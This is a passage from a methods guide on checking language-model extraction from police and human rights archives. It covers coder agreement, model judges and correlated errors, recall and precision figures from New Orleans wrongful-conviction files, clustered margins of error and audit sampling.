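They agree on 92 of the 100, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.92. Each of them says yes to 8% of the narratives. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would both say yes 0.08 × 0.08 of the time and both say no 0.92 × 0.92 of the time. Adding these gives an expected agreement, *p*ₑ, of 0.853. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

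κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders had both said yes to 46 narratives, both said no to 46, and still disagreed on eight, raw agreement would be the same 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one coder saw an allegation in 12 narratives, but both saw one in only four of those. Someone who answered no every time without opening the file would agree with coder A on 92 of the 100 narratives, as often as the trained coder B did. But kappa is unstable when it depends on so few cases. If coder B had said yes to one more of coder A's eight, kappa would rise from 0.46 to about 0.55. Kappa also tends to fall as a category becomes rarer, even if the coders are just as careful, so it is best to publish the four counts alongside it.

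If an act appears in 8% of documents, a session of 10 to 15 documents like those in Guatemala would include only about one that contains it. To measure agreement on a rare violation, a project has to deliberately include enough likely examples in the test.

### The ceiling on a model's score

Disagreement between coders limits how well any model can appear to do. If coder A's answers were the reference, coder B, who is just as careful, would have a precision and recall of 50%.

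Even a model that made no mistakes would score below 100% when graded against coder A's answers. Suppose four of the eight disputed narratives contain an allegation, two that only coder A caught and two that only coder B caught. The perfect model would flag eight narratives in all, and six of them would be among the eight on coder A's list, so its measured precision and recall would both be 75%. A model that had learned coder A's habits from earlier examples could score higher.

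The two coders could raise this ceiling by rereading the eight disputed narratives together or by asking a third person to settle them. Neither step would catch any allegations that both coders missed in the other 88.

*Disaggregating Repression* (Cordell, Clay and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter. Student research assistants marked sentences in annual human rights reports that contained allegations of killing, torture, disappearance or political imprisonment. Their instructions were to include a sentence when in doubt, because it was easy to delete later. The researchers then trained older, simpler kinds of machine learning model on these labels and tested them on 33,069 other hand-coded sentences.

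The combined model flagged 1,734 sentences that the coders had not marked and missed 3,447 that they had. These counts imply a precision of about 59% and a recall of about 41%, although the paper prints the two figures the other way round. When the researchers reviewed the 1,734 apparent false positives, they found many genuine allegations that the coders had missed. If half were genuine, the model's true precision was about 79%. Some of the 3,447 omissions counted as errors only because the coders had followed instructions to include doubtful sentences. Cordell and colleagues still call human coding the gold standard. It was the best standard they had, but it contained enough errors to change the assessment of the model.

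Expert labels have the same problem. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) used medical papers with existing reference answers to test a system for processing long documents. It found that the reference answers included many drug reactions the papers did not discuss and omitted some real ones.

### Whose reading becomes the reference

In Guatemala, the coders were outsiders reading the records of a disbanded police force. In other projects, the institution that wrote the records has already coded them, and it is tempting to use those codes as reference answers because no new coding is needed.

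The Invisible Institute, a grassroots organisation in Chicago, obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of complaints against the city's police officers, spanning decades. Its project *Beneath the Surface* used them to investigate gender-based violence by police. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* explains that the official categories hid some of this violence. If a complainant alleged sexual misconduct during a search, the police department might code the whole complaint as "improper search of person", and anyone searching the official public reports for sexual misconduct would miss it.

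HRDAG trained a team of community organisers, human rights experts and other community members to read the descriptions of the allegations and code them again. Their categories included sexual violation, home invasion, stalking or domestic violence, neglect, and the policing of parents and children. These labels then helped train machine learning models that could process the entire collection.

Suppose one model extracts an allegation of sexual misconduct from the complaint about the search, and another extracts only "improper search of person." If the department's codes are the reference, the first model has produced a false positive and the second gets full marks. The scores reverse if the community team's codes are used, because the second model has missed a serious allegation. A high accuracy score against official codes might therefore mean only that the model has learned to reproduce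 the department's omissions.

A police lawyer could object that community organisers have a point of view too and may see sexual misconduct where a complaint describes only a rough search. The team could answer this by publishing its definitions and having outsiders code some of the same complaints. High agreement within the team would not answer it, because people who share an outlook may misread a complaint in the same way. The field also records only what the complainant alleged, so two people who disagree about whether an officer committed an assault can still check whether the complaint describes one.

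### A second model as judge

Human coding is slow, so many projects ask a second language model to judge the output of the first. Shankar and colleagues did this in a study of 227 California police records from various departments, a small sample of the hundreds of thousands that the California Police Records Access Project gathered. The task was to list every officer who had committed misconduct and summarise what each had done.

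The researchers had no reference answers. They compared four versions of their system, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The same model judged more than 1,500 of the outputs on three criteria, and one of the researchers then judged a random sample by hand.

| Criterion | Outputs checked by hand | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The officer has a specific name, not "Officer 1" | 100 | 96% |
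| The summary gives a date and a location | 100 | 97% |
| The summary describes each instance of misconduct extensively | 50 | 92% |

Shankar and colleagues concluded that the model was a reliable proxy for human judgment on this task. Chance does not explain the agreement. Kappa would be roughly 0.8 to 0.9 if the samples resembled the full set of outputs. The figure for the third criterion is less certain because it is based on only 50 summaries. The true rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

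Anyone can apply all three criteria without opening the police file, so a false summary can pass. For example, an entry that accused Paul Mercer, the civilian on the invented page, of beating a suspect on a given date at a given address would pass if it was detailed enough. The criteria also can't detect officers the system missed, because those officers have no summary to judge. So the 92% to 97% shows that the model could recognise a complete-looking summary about as well as one researcher could, but it doesn't measure how many accusations matched the documents or how many officers were missing.

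In another test in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini ranked 30 versions of a system for extracting clauses from contracts. Its ranking put roughly 82% of pairs in the same order as their scores against the reference answers. This is useful for choosing between two versions, but it doesn't establish the error rate of the one chosen.

The general argument for model judges runs as follows:

1. People cannot check every entry.
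2. Checking an entry against a page is easier than producing it.
3. On a sample that people have also checked, the judge reaches nearly the same verdicts as they do.
4. The judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that extracted the entries.
5. Therefore, the judge's approval is good evidence that an entry is correct, and approval by several judges is better still.

People can't check everything, since just reading the 50 police summaries took several hours. Checking whether the page calls Mercer a detective is easier than extracting that fact, because the judge only has to find his name, but checking whether the first model left anyone out is no easier, because the judge has to search the whole document again. A project can measure how often the judge agrees with people on a sample, provided that both answer the question that matters. The hardest assumption to defend is that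 the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the first model's.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 entries wrong, and a judge generally overlooks 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, about five wrong entries will get through. But if the judge misreads the page the same way in 30 of the 50 cases, those 30 will get through, along with about two of the other 20.

Some shared mistakes come from the text the models are given. If the text recognition software scrambled the box that lists Hollis, a judge that reads the same scrambled text is no more likely to find him than the first model was. Giving the judge the page image removes that cause, but two models can still make the same mistakes if they are similar.

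### Evidence that models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. One of their datasets covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

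Kim and colleagues also tried the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its own answers as the correct ones. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models better than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. So a project that upgrades its extraction model but keeps an older judge may count the new model's improvements as errors.

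Newer models have not solved this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two different prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much independent information as 3.5.

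Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. If each model had been right 92% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

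Adding weaker judges made the panel more diverse but not more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models. None of these tests involved extracting facts from case files, where errors may be more or less correlated. But they show that using a judge from a different company does not by itself make its errors independent.

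Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to watch for its known weaknesses with scope and negation. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and unwritten conventions that the human graders followed. If the conventions are the cause, the remedy is to improve the vocabulary. When every model disagrees with the coders in the same way, it is worth checking whether the definition lacks a rule before concluding that the models are wrong.

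Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. If one model labels Mercer a detective and another labels him an employer, at least one label is wrong, and a person should check the page. If both label him a detective, the label may be right, or both models may have labeled him that way only because his name appears in a police report.

Both Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues recommend checking judges against answers that people have verified. The most useful figure is the share of the first model's known errors, including omissions, that the judge catches. Overall agreement is a poor substitute, because when 95% of the entries are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect human checker 95% of the time.

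## Precision and recall measured on wrongful conviction files

Innocence Project New Orleans and HRDAG have published two studies that score language models against lists of the police officers named in wrongful conviction files. The models tested in 2023 and 2024 are now obsolete, but the studies' tables are still worth working through because they are detailed enough to show how much a figure like "91% recall" depends on the averaging method, the choice of documents and the list of correct names.

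### The 2023 study

Ibrahim and Shah first used a search pattern, without a language model, to pick out the one or two words after a title such as "Detective", "Sgt." or "Technician". In police reports, 84.5% of the names it returned were officers (precision), but it found only 51.8% of the officers (recall). In court transcripts, its precision was 86.6% and its recall 42.8%.

The researchers attributed the misses to the variety of language in the documents, but the pattern was also weaker than it needed to be. Its list of titles left out "Officer" and it could not match plurals, so it would have missed "Officer White" and all five men in "Detectives Gebbia, Venezia, Carole, Davillier and Woodall". A more careful pattern would have made the comparison fairer.

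They then tried GPT-4 on passages that a search step had selected from each document, using 15 combinations of settings. Four of these combinations differ only in document type and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Documents | Temperature | Reference names | Found | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 police reports | 1 | 125 | 105 | 2 | 98% | 84% |
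| 5 police reports | 0 | 66 | 60 | 56 | 52% | 91% |
| 4 transcripts | 1 | 37 | 34 | 27 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 transcripts | 0 | 72 | 53 | 29 | 65% | 74% |

The two rows that seem to show a higher temperature almost eliminating false positives in police reports cover different sets of reference names, 125 in one and 66 in the other. The samples are also small. With 37 names, one officer accounts for almost three percentage points, and one of the 15 settings covered only three files.

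GPT-4's recall ranged from 53% to 92% and was higher than the pattern's in all 15 settings in the table. But its precision was lower than the pattern's in all seven transcript settings and six of the eight report settings.

A language model can give a different answer each time it reads the same text, so Ibrahim and Shah also repeated the same question up to six times and combined the names from every run. They used GPT-3.5, which was much cheaper, and tracked a score that gives recall more weight than precision. On police reports, the score rose with each run up to the fourth and more slowly after that, while on transcripts it kept rising until the sixth. They settled on four runs.

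In the journal version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues report combined scores between 0.73 and 0.84 for the standard models after repeated runs. The gains were smaller than they would be if misses were random. If each run missed a random 20% of the officers, two runs together would miss 4% and four runs would miss fewer than one in 500. The models probably missed some officers every time, as they would miss Hollis if the text recognition software had scrambled his name. False names also accumulate from run to run, and the combined score does not separate the two effects.

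The journal version also compares models by their best score in five attempts. This inflates every model's score, especially when results vary widely between attempts. A version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on 300 examples scored 0.859 on police reports, against 0.842 for the best model without this training, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recognised the problem and planned to run each model 100 times. They also reported scores as high as 0.95 for the newer GPT-4 Turbo when it received much longer passages.

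### Reading page by page

By 2024, models could take in a document of several hundred pages at once, so the search step may no longer have been necessary. Ibrahim and Passmore compared three approaches on ten police reports and nine transcripts. The model read the whole document at once, read every page separately, or read separately only the pages where an older program had found the most names. They also tried giving the models images of the pages instead of recognised text.

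| What the model read | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page separately | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| The 75% of pages with most names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The 50% with most names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| The 25% with most names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.58 |
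| The whole document at once | Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| | Mistral NeMo | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Page images, one at a time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Sonnet found almost twice as many officers when it read page by page as when it read the whole document. HRDAG attributes this to the models' known weaknesses with long inputs, such as difficulty retrieving details. Repetition probably helped too, because a model that misses an officer on 29 pages can still find him on the thirtieth. Likewise, if a witness appears on 30 pages, the model has 30 chances to list him as an officer by mistake, which would help explain why precision fell as recall rose.

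HRDAG did not consider the low precision a serious problem, because the model also had to describe each person's role. For example, one model listed Thomas Burns, the victim's father, but gave his role as "Not a law enforcement officer", so a simple filter would remove him.

That is a good argument for asking for the role, but the study doesn't report how many of the false positives were like Burns, or what precision and recall were after filtering. The table covers only the list before filtering. Filtering would not remove Paul Mercer, the civilian on the invented page, because the model called him a detective, and it could remove a real officer whose role the model got wrong.

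The models still cost far less than human reviewers. Haiku found 16 of the 17 officers in a 227-page transcript for $0.12. Sonnet cost $1.53 for the same document and Opus $7.65. HRDAG estimated that a person would need about five hours, or $150 at $30 an hour. At those rates, the 300,000-page collection would cost roughly $160 with Haiku, $2,000 with Sonnet and $200,000 with people.

Haiku also returned 52 false positives from that transcript, so a reviewer would have 68 names to look up. At a minute per name, checking them would cost about $34, almost 300 times the cost of the extraction. To find the seventeenth officer, whom Haiku missed, the reviewer would have to read the transcript.

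### Averaging documents or counting names

The overall recall of 0.91 for Haiku covers documents with very different results.

| Document | Officers listed | Found | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven documents with no omissions | 106 | 106 | 100% | 309 |
| Police report | 31 | 30 | 97% | 36 |
| Transcript of 227 pages | 17 | 16 | 94% | 52 |
| Police report | 13 | 12 | 92% | 39 |
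| Court exhibit of 185 pages | 32 | 29 | 91% | 165 |
| Police report | 5 | 4 | 80% | 9 |
| Short transcript | 5 | 4 | 80% | 13 |
| Police report | 11 | 8 | 73% | 6 |
| Handwritten police report | 11 | 3 | 27% | 26 |
| All 19 documents | 231 | 212 | 92% | 655 |

The document average for this table, the mean of its 19 recall figures, is 91.2%. The pooled rate, officers found divided by officers listed, is 212 out of 231, or 91.8%. The average gives a report with five officers as much weight as an exhibit with 32, while the pooled rate gives every officer the same weight. HRDAG's text presents 0.912 and "212 out of 232" as the same figure, but 0.912 is the document average, and the rows of its table add up to 231.

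Haiku's recall is nearly the same whether it is averaged across documents or pooled, but its precision is 29% as a document average and 24% when pooled. The exhibit produced a quarter of all the false positives but counts for only one nineteenth of the document average. Someone estimating how many names a reviewer will have to reject needs the pooled figure.

HRDAG also published the number of names each model missed when it read page by page. These counts are enough to calculate the pooled recall of all four models.

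| Model | Document average | Pooled recall | Officers missed, of 231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 92.2% | 18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91% | 91.8% | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% | 81.4% | 43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 74.5% | 59 |

Sonnet's lead over Haiku is one officer. The lead looks larger in the document average partly because Sonnet found two more names than Haiku in the handwritten report, where each name adds nine percentage points to that document's recall. The Mixtral models score about five points higher when the documents are pooled because they did worse on documents that name few officers.

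The pooled rate tells a lawyer the chance that a given officer's appearance in a given document was recorded in the table. The document average describes how complete the list from a typical document will be, and neither figure is a rate per case.

### The margin of error

Haiku's pooled recall on these 19 documents is 91.8%, but a project needs to know how it would do on the rest of the collection. If the 231 names were independent, like 231 separate coin tosses, the usual 95% margin of error would be

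1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) = 1.96 × √(0.918 × 0.082/231) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points either way, where *p* is the pooled recall and *N* is the number of names.

But names in the same document are not independent. They share one scan, one layout and one pass of text recognition, so when something goes wrong the model tends to miss several together. Haiku missed eight of the 11 officers in the handwritten report. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and the margin of error has to take account of how much the clusters differ. A standard formula is

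1.96 × √(*k*/(*k* − 1) × Σ(*f* − *pn*)²) / *N*

where *k* is the number of documents, *n* is the number of officers listed in a document, and *f* is the number found there. The term *f* − *pn* is the gap between the officers found in that document and the number expected at the overall rate. In the handwritten report, Haiku should have found about 10.1 officers at that rate and found three, a gap of −7.1, which is 50.3 when squared. The squared gaps of all 19 documents add up to 67.6, so this one report accounts for three quarters of the total.

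This doubles the margin to about 7.2 points, so Haiku's recall plausibly lies between about 85% and 99%. The range should be a little wider still because there are only 19 documents.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Here it is about 4.1, so the 231 names carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. For documents of equal size, it is approximately

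1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

where *b* is the number of names per document and *ρ* measures how far names in the same document share the same fate. If *ρ* is 0, clustering makes no difference. If *ρ* is 1, the model finds either every name in a document or none, and each document counts as a single observation. These documents average 12 names, so a design effect of 4.1 corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.28. More names from the same documents would therefore narrow the margin much less than more documents would.

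Without the handwritten report, Haiku's recall would be 95%, with a margin of 3.3 points and a design effect of only 1.3. That figure would be misleading for any collection that contains such reports. If a fifth of a collection's officers appeared in reports this difficult, and the model found 27% of those officers and 95% of the rest, its overall recall would be about 81%. The 27% comes from one report, which is far too little evidence to predict overall recall with any confidence.

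HRDAG observed that all the models did better on full names than on single words such as surnames, but for Haiku the difference may come mostly from one page of the handwritten report. Haiku missed 11 of 55 single-word names (20%) and eight of 176 longer ones (5%). Eight of the 11 single-word misses came from that report. In the other 18 documents, Haiku missed three of 45 single-word names (7%), which is close to its rate for longer names.

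The 7.2-point figure may still be too low. The calculation treats the 19 documents as a random sample, but the study doesn't describe them as one. Some of the documents probably come from the same cases. Sergeant Martin Venezia, for example, is among the officers in at least three. Documents from one case may share a scanner, a typist or a set of photocopies, so there are probably fewer than 19 independent observations.

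HRDAG published a different margin, 0.029, which it obtained by running Haiku five times on the same 19 documents, page by page. This margin measures how much the score varies when the same model rereads the same documents, not how much it would vary on other documents. HRDAG ran this test only on Haiku because of the cost, and expected the other models to vary by a similar amount. Sonnet's two-point lead is smaller than this margin.

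The score on an individual document can vary more from run to run than the overall score does. In an earlier round, HRDAG found that Haiku had a recall of 97% on the court exhibit, compared with 91% in the published results. A lawyer could therefore search the table for an officer and find nothing, even though another run of the same model might have found that officer.

### Where the list of officers came from

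All these figures depend on the reference list. HRDAG writes that it identified the names "through regex patterns", the same general kind of search as the 2023 baseline. This could overstate recall. A pattern finds officers whose names follow a title, and those are also the easiest for a language model to find. If an officer appears without a title, both the pattern and the model may miss him, and the omission will not lower the model's measured recall.

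The list can't have come from patterns alone. It includes Anderson and Prescott, whose names appear without a title in the handwritten report, and it spells Lynn Anderson correctly, although the recognised text misspells the name, so somebody must have looked at the page. Other entries look less carefully checked, such as "Hanet Crackum", which is probably a misreading that nobody corrected. Most likely, the first draft came from patterns, and people then added to it and corrected it, at least in some documents.

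If the list lacked 20 officers and Haiku had found half of them, Haiku's true recall would be 222 out of 251, or 88%. If Haiku had found none of them, it would be 84%. In the first case precision would rise, because ten of the apparent false positives would be correct. To check whether the list is complete, two people could read a few of the documents without seeing it and write down every officer they find.

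HRDAG's loose rule for matching names also tends to raise measured recall, so 92% is probably a generous estimate.

### French appeal decisions

Models can score much higher on tidier documents. Zambrano (2024), in *Case Law as Data*, tested two open models on 400 decisions of French appeal courts, 100 each on psychiatric commitment, detention before deportation, wrongful dismissal and workplace harassment. The models answered two yes-or-no questions about each decision, one about the first court's ruling and one about the appeal court's. Llama 3 70B made one to nine errors per 100 decisions, depending on the question and the instructions. Mixtral 8x7B, which the New Orleans researchers also used, made three to 31.

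This task was easier than listing officers. French decisions follow a standard structure, with the ruling in roughly the last tenth, so Zambrano could give the models only the first and last 2,000 characters of each decision. The same cut would have removed almost all of the New Orleans exhibit, including page 22, the only page that names Detective Woodall. Each French question also had exactly one answer, whereas a model listing officers must find an unknown number of them.

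The answers were also unevenly distributed, so high accuracy was less impressive than it sounds. First-instance judges had extended 90 of the 100 psychiatric commitments. With one set of instructions, Llama 3 made nine errors on that question, only one fewer than a program that always answered "extended", and it correctly identified just seven of the ten releases. Different instructions reduced the errors to two. In the harassment appeals, Llama 3 made errors on seven of the 35 claims that the court had rejected, compared with one of the 65 awards.

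Zambrano's best result was one error in 100. Its margin of error is simpler to calculate than those of the New Orleans figures because each decision supplies one answer to each question, so names aren't clustered within documents. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Zambrano labelled all the decisions alone, so there is no measure of how often a second lawyer would have disagreed.

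### Newer models

The finding about page images is the most outdated of the New Orleans results. In 2024, the Claude models found far fewer officers in images than in recognised text. Newer models that read images directly usually beat the older text recognition programs, as Gardella and colleagues found on the Uruguayan archive. Which of them is best depends on how the pages are averaged. Qwen 3.6 did best on the median page, but Surya-OCR had the lowest average error rate, at 8.87% of characters, because it failed less badly on the worst pages. A project that must avoid losing whole pages might prefer Surya-OCR.

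*Seeing Justice Clearly* (2025) tested systems that translate handwritten legal documents from Marathi, an Indian language, into English. It reports that existing text recognition systems handle print reasonably well but often fail on handwritten legal material. These results cover only one language, so they don't provide an error rate for English police reports.

Walia and colleagues tested bc2, a redaction tool that uses GPT-4.1, on American police reports. The tool has to find and remove every name in a narrative. It failed to remove a name or another item that California requires it to redact in only 3.3% of narratives, whereas Haiku missed at least one officer in eight of the 19 New Orleans documents.

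The tasks differ too much to treat this as a measure of progress. A tool that removes every name does not need to distinguish officers' names from others. The test started from text that bc2 had already extracted, so a name lost in text recognition would not have counted as a failure. It also covered only the narrative sections of the reports, not form boxes like the one where Haiku missed most of its officers.

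Names are harder to extract when the text is unreliable. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to identify the speakers in transcripts of public meetings, which often contain partial names and phonetic misspellings. The model's recall was 84% and its precision 78%, even when only the surname had to match. Most of the errors were real names attached to the wrong stretch of speech, and few were invented names. Courtroom transcripts usually identify speakers more clearly, but a police interview transcribed by software could have the same problem.

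*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a test that sorted pages from California police misconduct files instead of extracting names. The goal was to find the first page of each notice telling an officer that they were under investigation. GPT-4o-mini labeled each page from its text. People reviewed a subset of its labels and judged about 88% correct, 7% wrong and 5% unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer and larger model that also saw the page image, agreed with the human reviewers on 91.5% of about 460 pages where both gave a clear answer.

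This does not show that the newer model was better. Leaving out the unclear pages raises GPT-4o-mini's figure to about 93%. The reviewers also saw its answer and reasons before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Claude disagreed with the reviewers mostly on borderline documents, such as orders to hand in equipment, which it counted as notices more often. A stronger model would not necessarily remove those disagreements, because they depend partly on what the project counts as a notice.

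None of these newer tests repeats the New Orleans task of listing every officer in a long, mixed and partly handwritten file. Current models would very probably do better than Haiku did on the 19 documents, especially on the scrambled form in the handwritten report. How much better they would do on the other 300,000 pages depends on how many similar reports the collection contains, and testing on the 19 documents can't show that.

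## Drawing an audit sample

Claude 3 Haiku found 92% of the listed officers in 19 New Orleans documents, but that figure may not hold for the rest of the 300,000 pages, because HRDAG did not present the 19 as a random sample. To estimate its error rate on a whole collection, a project needs an audit sample, a set of records that it draws by a known chance procedure and has people check against the page. A few hundred records are often enough, even for a collection of millions.

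### Choosing by chance

In a probability sample, every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances don't have to be equal. Because selection doesn't depend on whether the model got a record right, the error rate in the sample differs from the rate in the collection only through random variation, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

Drawing a random sample of scanned pages is easy. The team numbers every page, has a computer pick numbers at random, and keeps the seed, a starting value that lets anyone repeat the draw. Sticking to the pages drawn is harder. If a page is illegible, the checkers have to record it as illegible, because replacing it with the next readable page would remove from the sample the kind of page on which the model does worst.

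Most informal checks work differently. In a spot check, a reviewer opens whichever entries are easiest to reach, often those at the top of the table. A convenience set consists of files somebody already has, such as those from exoneration cases, which lawyers may have copied and sorted with unusual care. Other teams pick pages that look hard. This is a good way to discover how a model fails, but it exaggerates how often the model fails. People can also misjudge which pages are hard, as HRDAG's reviewer did with the neat handwritten report.

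Archivists also take samples, but Guberek and Hedstrom point out that they usually do so to decide which records to keep, and often choose the records that seem richest in information. Historians may find such a sample useful, but an error rate measured on it would apply only to unusually rich records.

The team also has to decide whether to number table entries or pages. If it samples entries from the finished table, it can estimate precision, but it can't find omissions. Hollis, the officer the model left out on the invented page, has no entry to sample. Sampling pages can reveal both wrong entries and omissions, provided that the list of pages includes the discard pile.

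### How many records to check

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a team needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent records. It has to guess *p* first, preferably from a small pilot. For an error rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points,

*n* = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

The formula does not include the size of the collection. A random sample of 456 pages has practically the same sampling error whether it comes from 300,000 pages or 80 million. The collection's size matters only when the sample is a large part of it. For a collection of 1,000 pages, a sample of about 314 would be enough.

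Cutting the margin to 1 point takes four times as many records, about 1,825. The margin will also be wider than planned if the guess at *p* is too low. For example, if the true error rate is 10%, 456 records will give a margin of about 2.8 points.

The formula also assumes independent records. If names cluster within documents as they did in the New Orleans test, where the design effect was 4.1, a team would need to check about 1,870 names.

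An error rate of 5% doesn't show whether a particular entry is wrong, such as the one for Paul Mercer, the civilian whom the model called a detective, so a lawyer who plans to name him still has to check the page. The rate also applies only to the pages on the list, which leaves out any pages that a police department withheld or the scanner skipped.

### When the checkers find no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent records contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 records, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that checks 300 records and finds no errors therefore cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 1%, which would mean about 3,000 wrong records in a table of 300,000.

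If a team checks *n* records and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, the team would have to check about 3,000 records and find every one correct.

One error among 300 sampled entries raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Correcting that entry doesn't lower the limit, because the sample represents many other entries that nobody has checked.

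### Typed and handwritten pages

A random sample may include very few of the kind of pages that cause most errors. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the collection into groups, called strata, and drawing separately from each. The team must then weight the result for each checked page by the number of pages it represents in the collection.

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 pages, 90% are typed and 10% are handwritten. The model makes an error on 2% of the typed pages and 30% of the handwritten ones, and the team checks 300 of each.

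| | Pages in the collection | Pages checked | Pages with errors | Pages each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90,000 | 300 | 6 | 300 |
| Handwritten | 10,000 | 300 | 90 | 33.3 |

Without weights, the team would report 96 errors in 600 pages, or 16%. With weights, the six typed pages with errors represent 1,800 pages, and the 90 handwritten ones represent 3,000. The total is 4,800 pages out of 100,000, or 4.8%, which is the true rate.

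The equal split gives a much more precise estimate for handwritten pages. With 300 of them, the margin of error on the 30% is about 5 points. A simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 handwritten pages, and the margin would be about 12 points. The margin on the overall rate is also slightly smaller, at about 1.5 points with the stratified sample and 1.7 with the simple one.

Even when the overall error rate is 4.8%, a lawyer whose client's file consists of a detective's handwritten notes faces a rate of 30%. Averaging over fields can be just as misleading. If nine fields in a table have an error rate of 1% and the tenth, the officer's role, has a rate of 20%, the average is 2.9%. Errors in a small agency's files may barely affect the overall rate. If a sheriff's office supplies 1% of the pages and the model gets half of them wrong because it misreads the form, this adds only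 half a point to the overall rate, and a random sample of 456 pages would include four or five from that office.

The same can happen with a language or a decade, so the team has to decide before drawing the sample which groups need their own figures. A 2-point margin for each of ten agencies would take about 4,560 records, so most projects will have to accept wider margins. With 100 pages per agency and an error rate near 5%, the margin is about 4 points. That sample is still large enough to reveal an agency where half the pages are wrong.

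### Why tuning pages cannot be audit pages

Teams improve a prompt by looking at the model's mistakes and adding instructions. If the model misses a crime laboratory photographer, they tell it to include photographers, and it then finds that one. The score on the pages they checked will usually rise more than the score on the rest of the collection, which may have problems the team never saw.

Choosing the prompt that scores best on the audit pages also makes the error rate look too low, even if nobody reads the mistakes. If 20 prompts all have a true error rate of 10% and the team tests each one on a different random set of 100 pages, the best will typically show about 5% by luck. Using the same 100 pages for all of them makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The team can avoid the problem by setting the audit pages aside at the start and not using them until the prompt is final.

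An audit also applies only to the model and prompt that produced the table. A new model may fix the old errors and make others, perhaps on pages that the old model processed correctly. If nobody has used the audit pages to make decisions, the team could run the new version on them and compare the results. But a bad audit is often the reason for the change, and once the team has studied those mistakes, the pages have become tuning pages and the team needs a fresh sample. The old reference answers are still useful for developing the next prompt.

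### Sampling 80 million pages in Guatemala

In the Guatemalan police archive project, people coded a sample of documents to estimate what the archive contained. An extraction project can use the same kind of sample to estimate how often its model is wrong, and few such projects will face a collection as difficult as this one.

*Studying Millions of Rescued Documents*, by Guzmán, Guberek and colleagues, describes the discovery of the records of Guatemala's National Police, which the country had disbanded after the civil war of 1960 to 1996. During the truth commission's investigation, officials had denied that the records existed. In July 2005, an explosion at a munitions dump near Guatemala City made people worry about explosives stored near their homes. A team from the state's human rights ombudsman inspected a police compound and found rooms full of the records, some of them soaked by rain.

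At two minutes a page, one person working full time would need about 1,300 years to read the archive. Patrick Ball, who then directed HRDAG, recommended a random sample. Daniel Guzmán, one of the statisticians who designed it, explains why in *Speaking Stats to Justice*, published in *Chance*. A sample would quickly give a general picture of the archive and stand up better to political attacks. If opponents accused the staff of picking out incriminating papers, the staff could reply that they had selected the papers at random.

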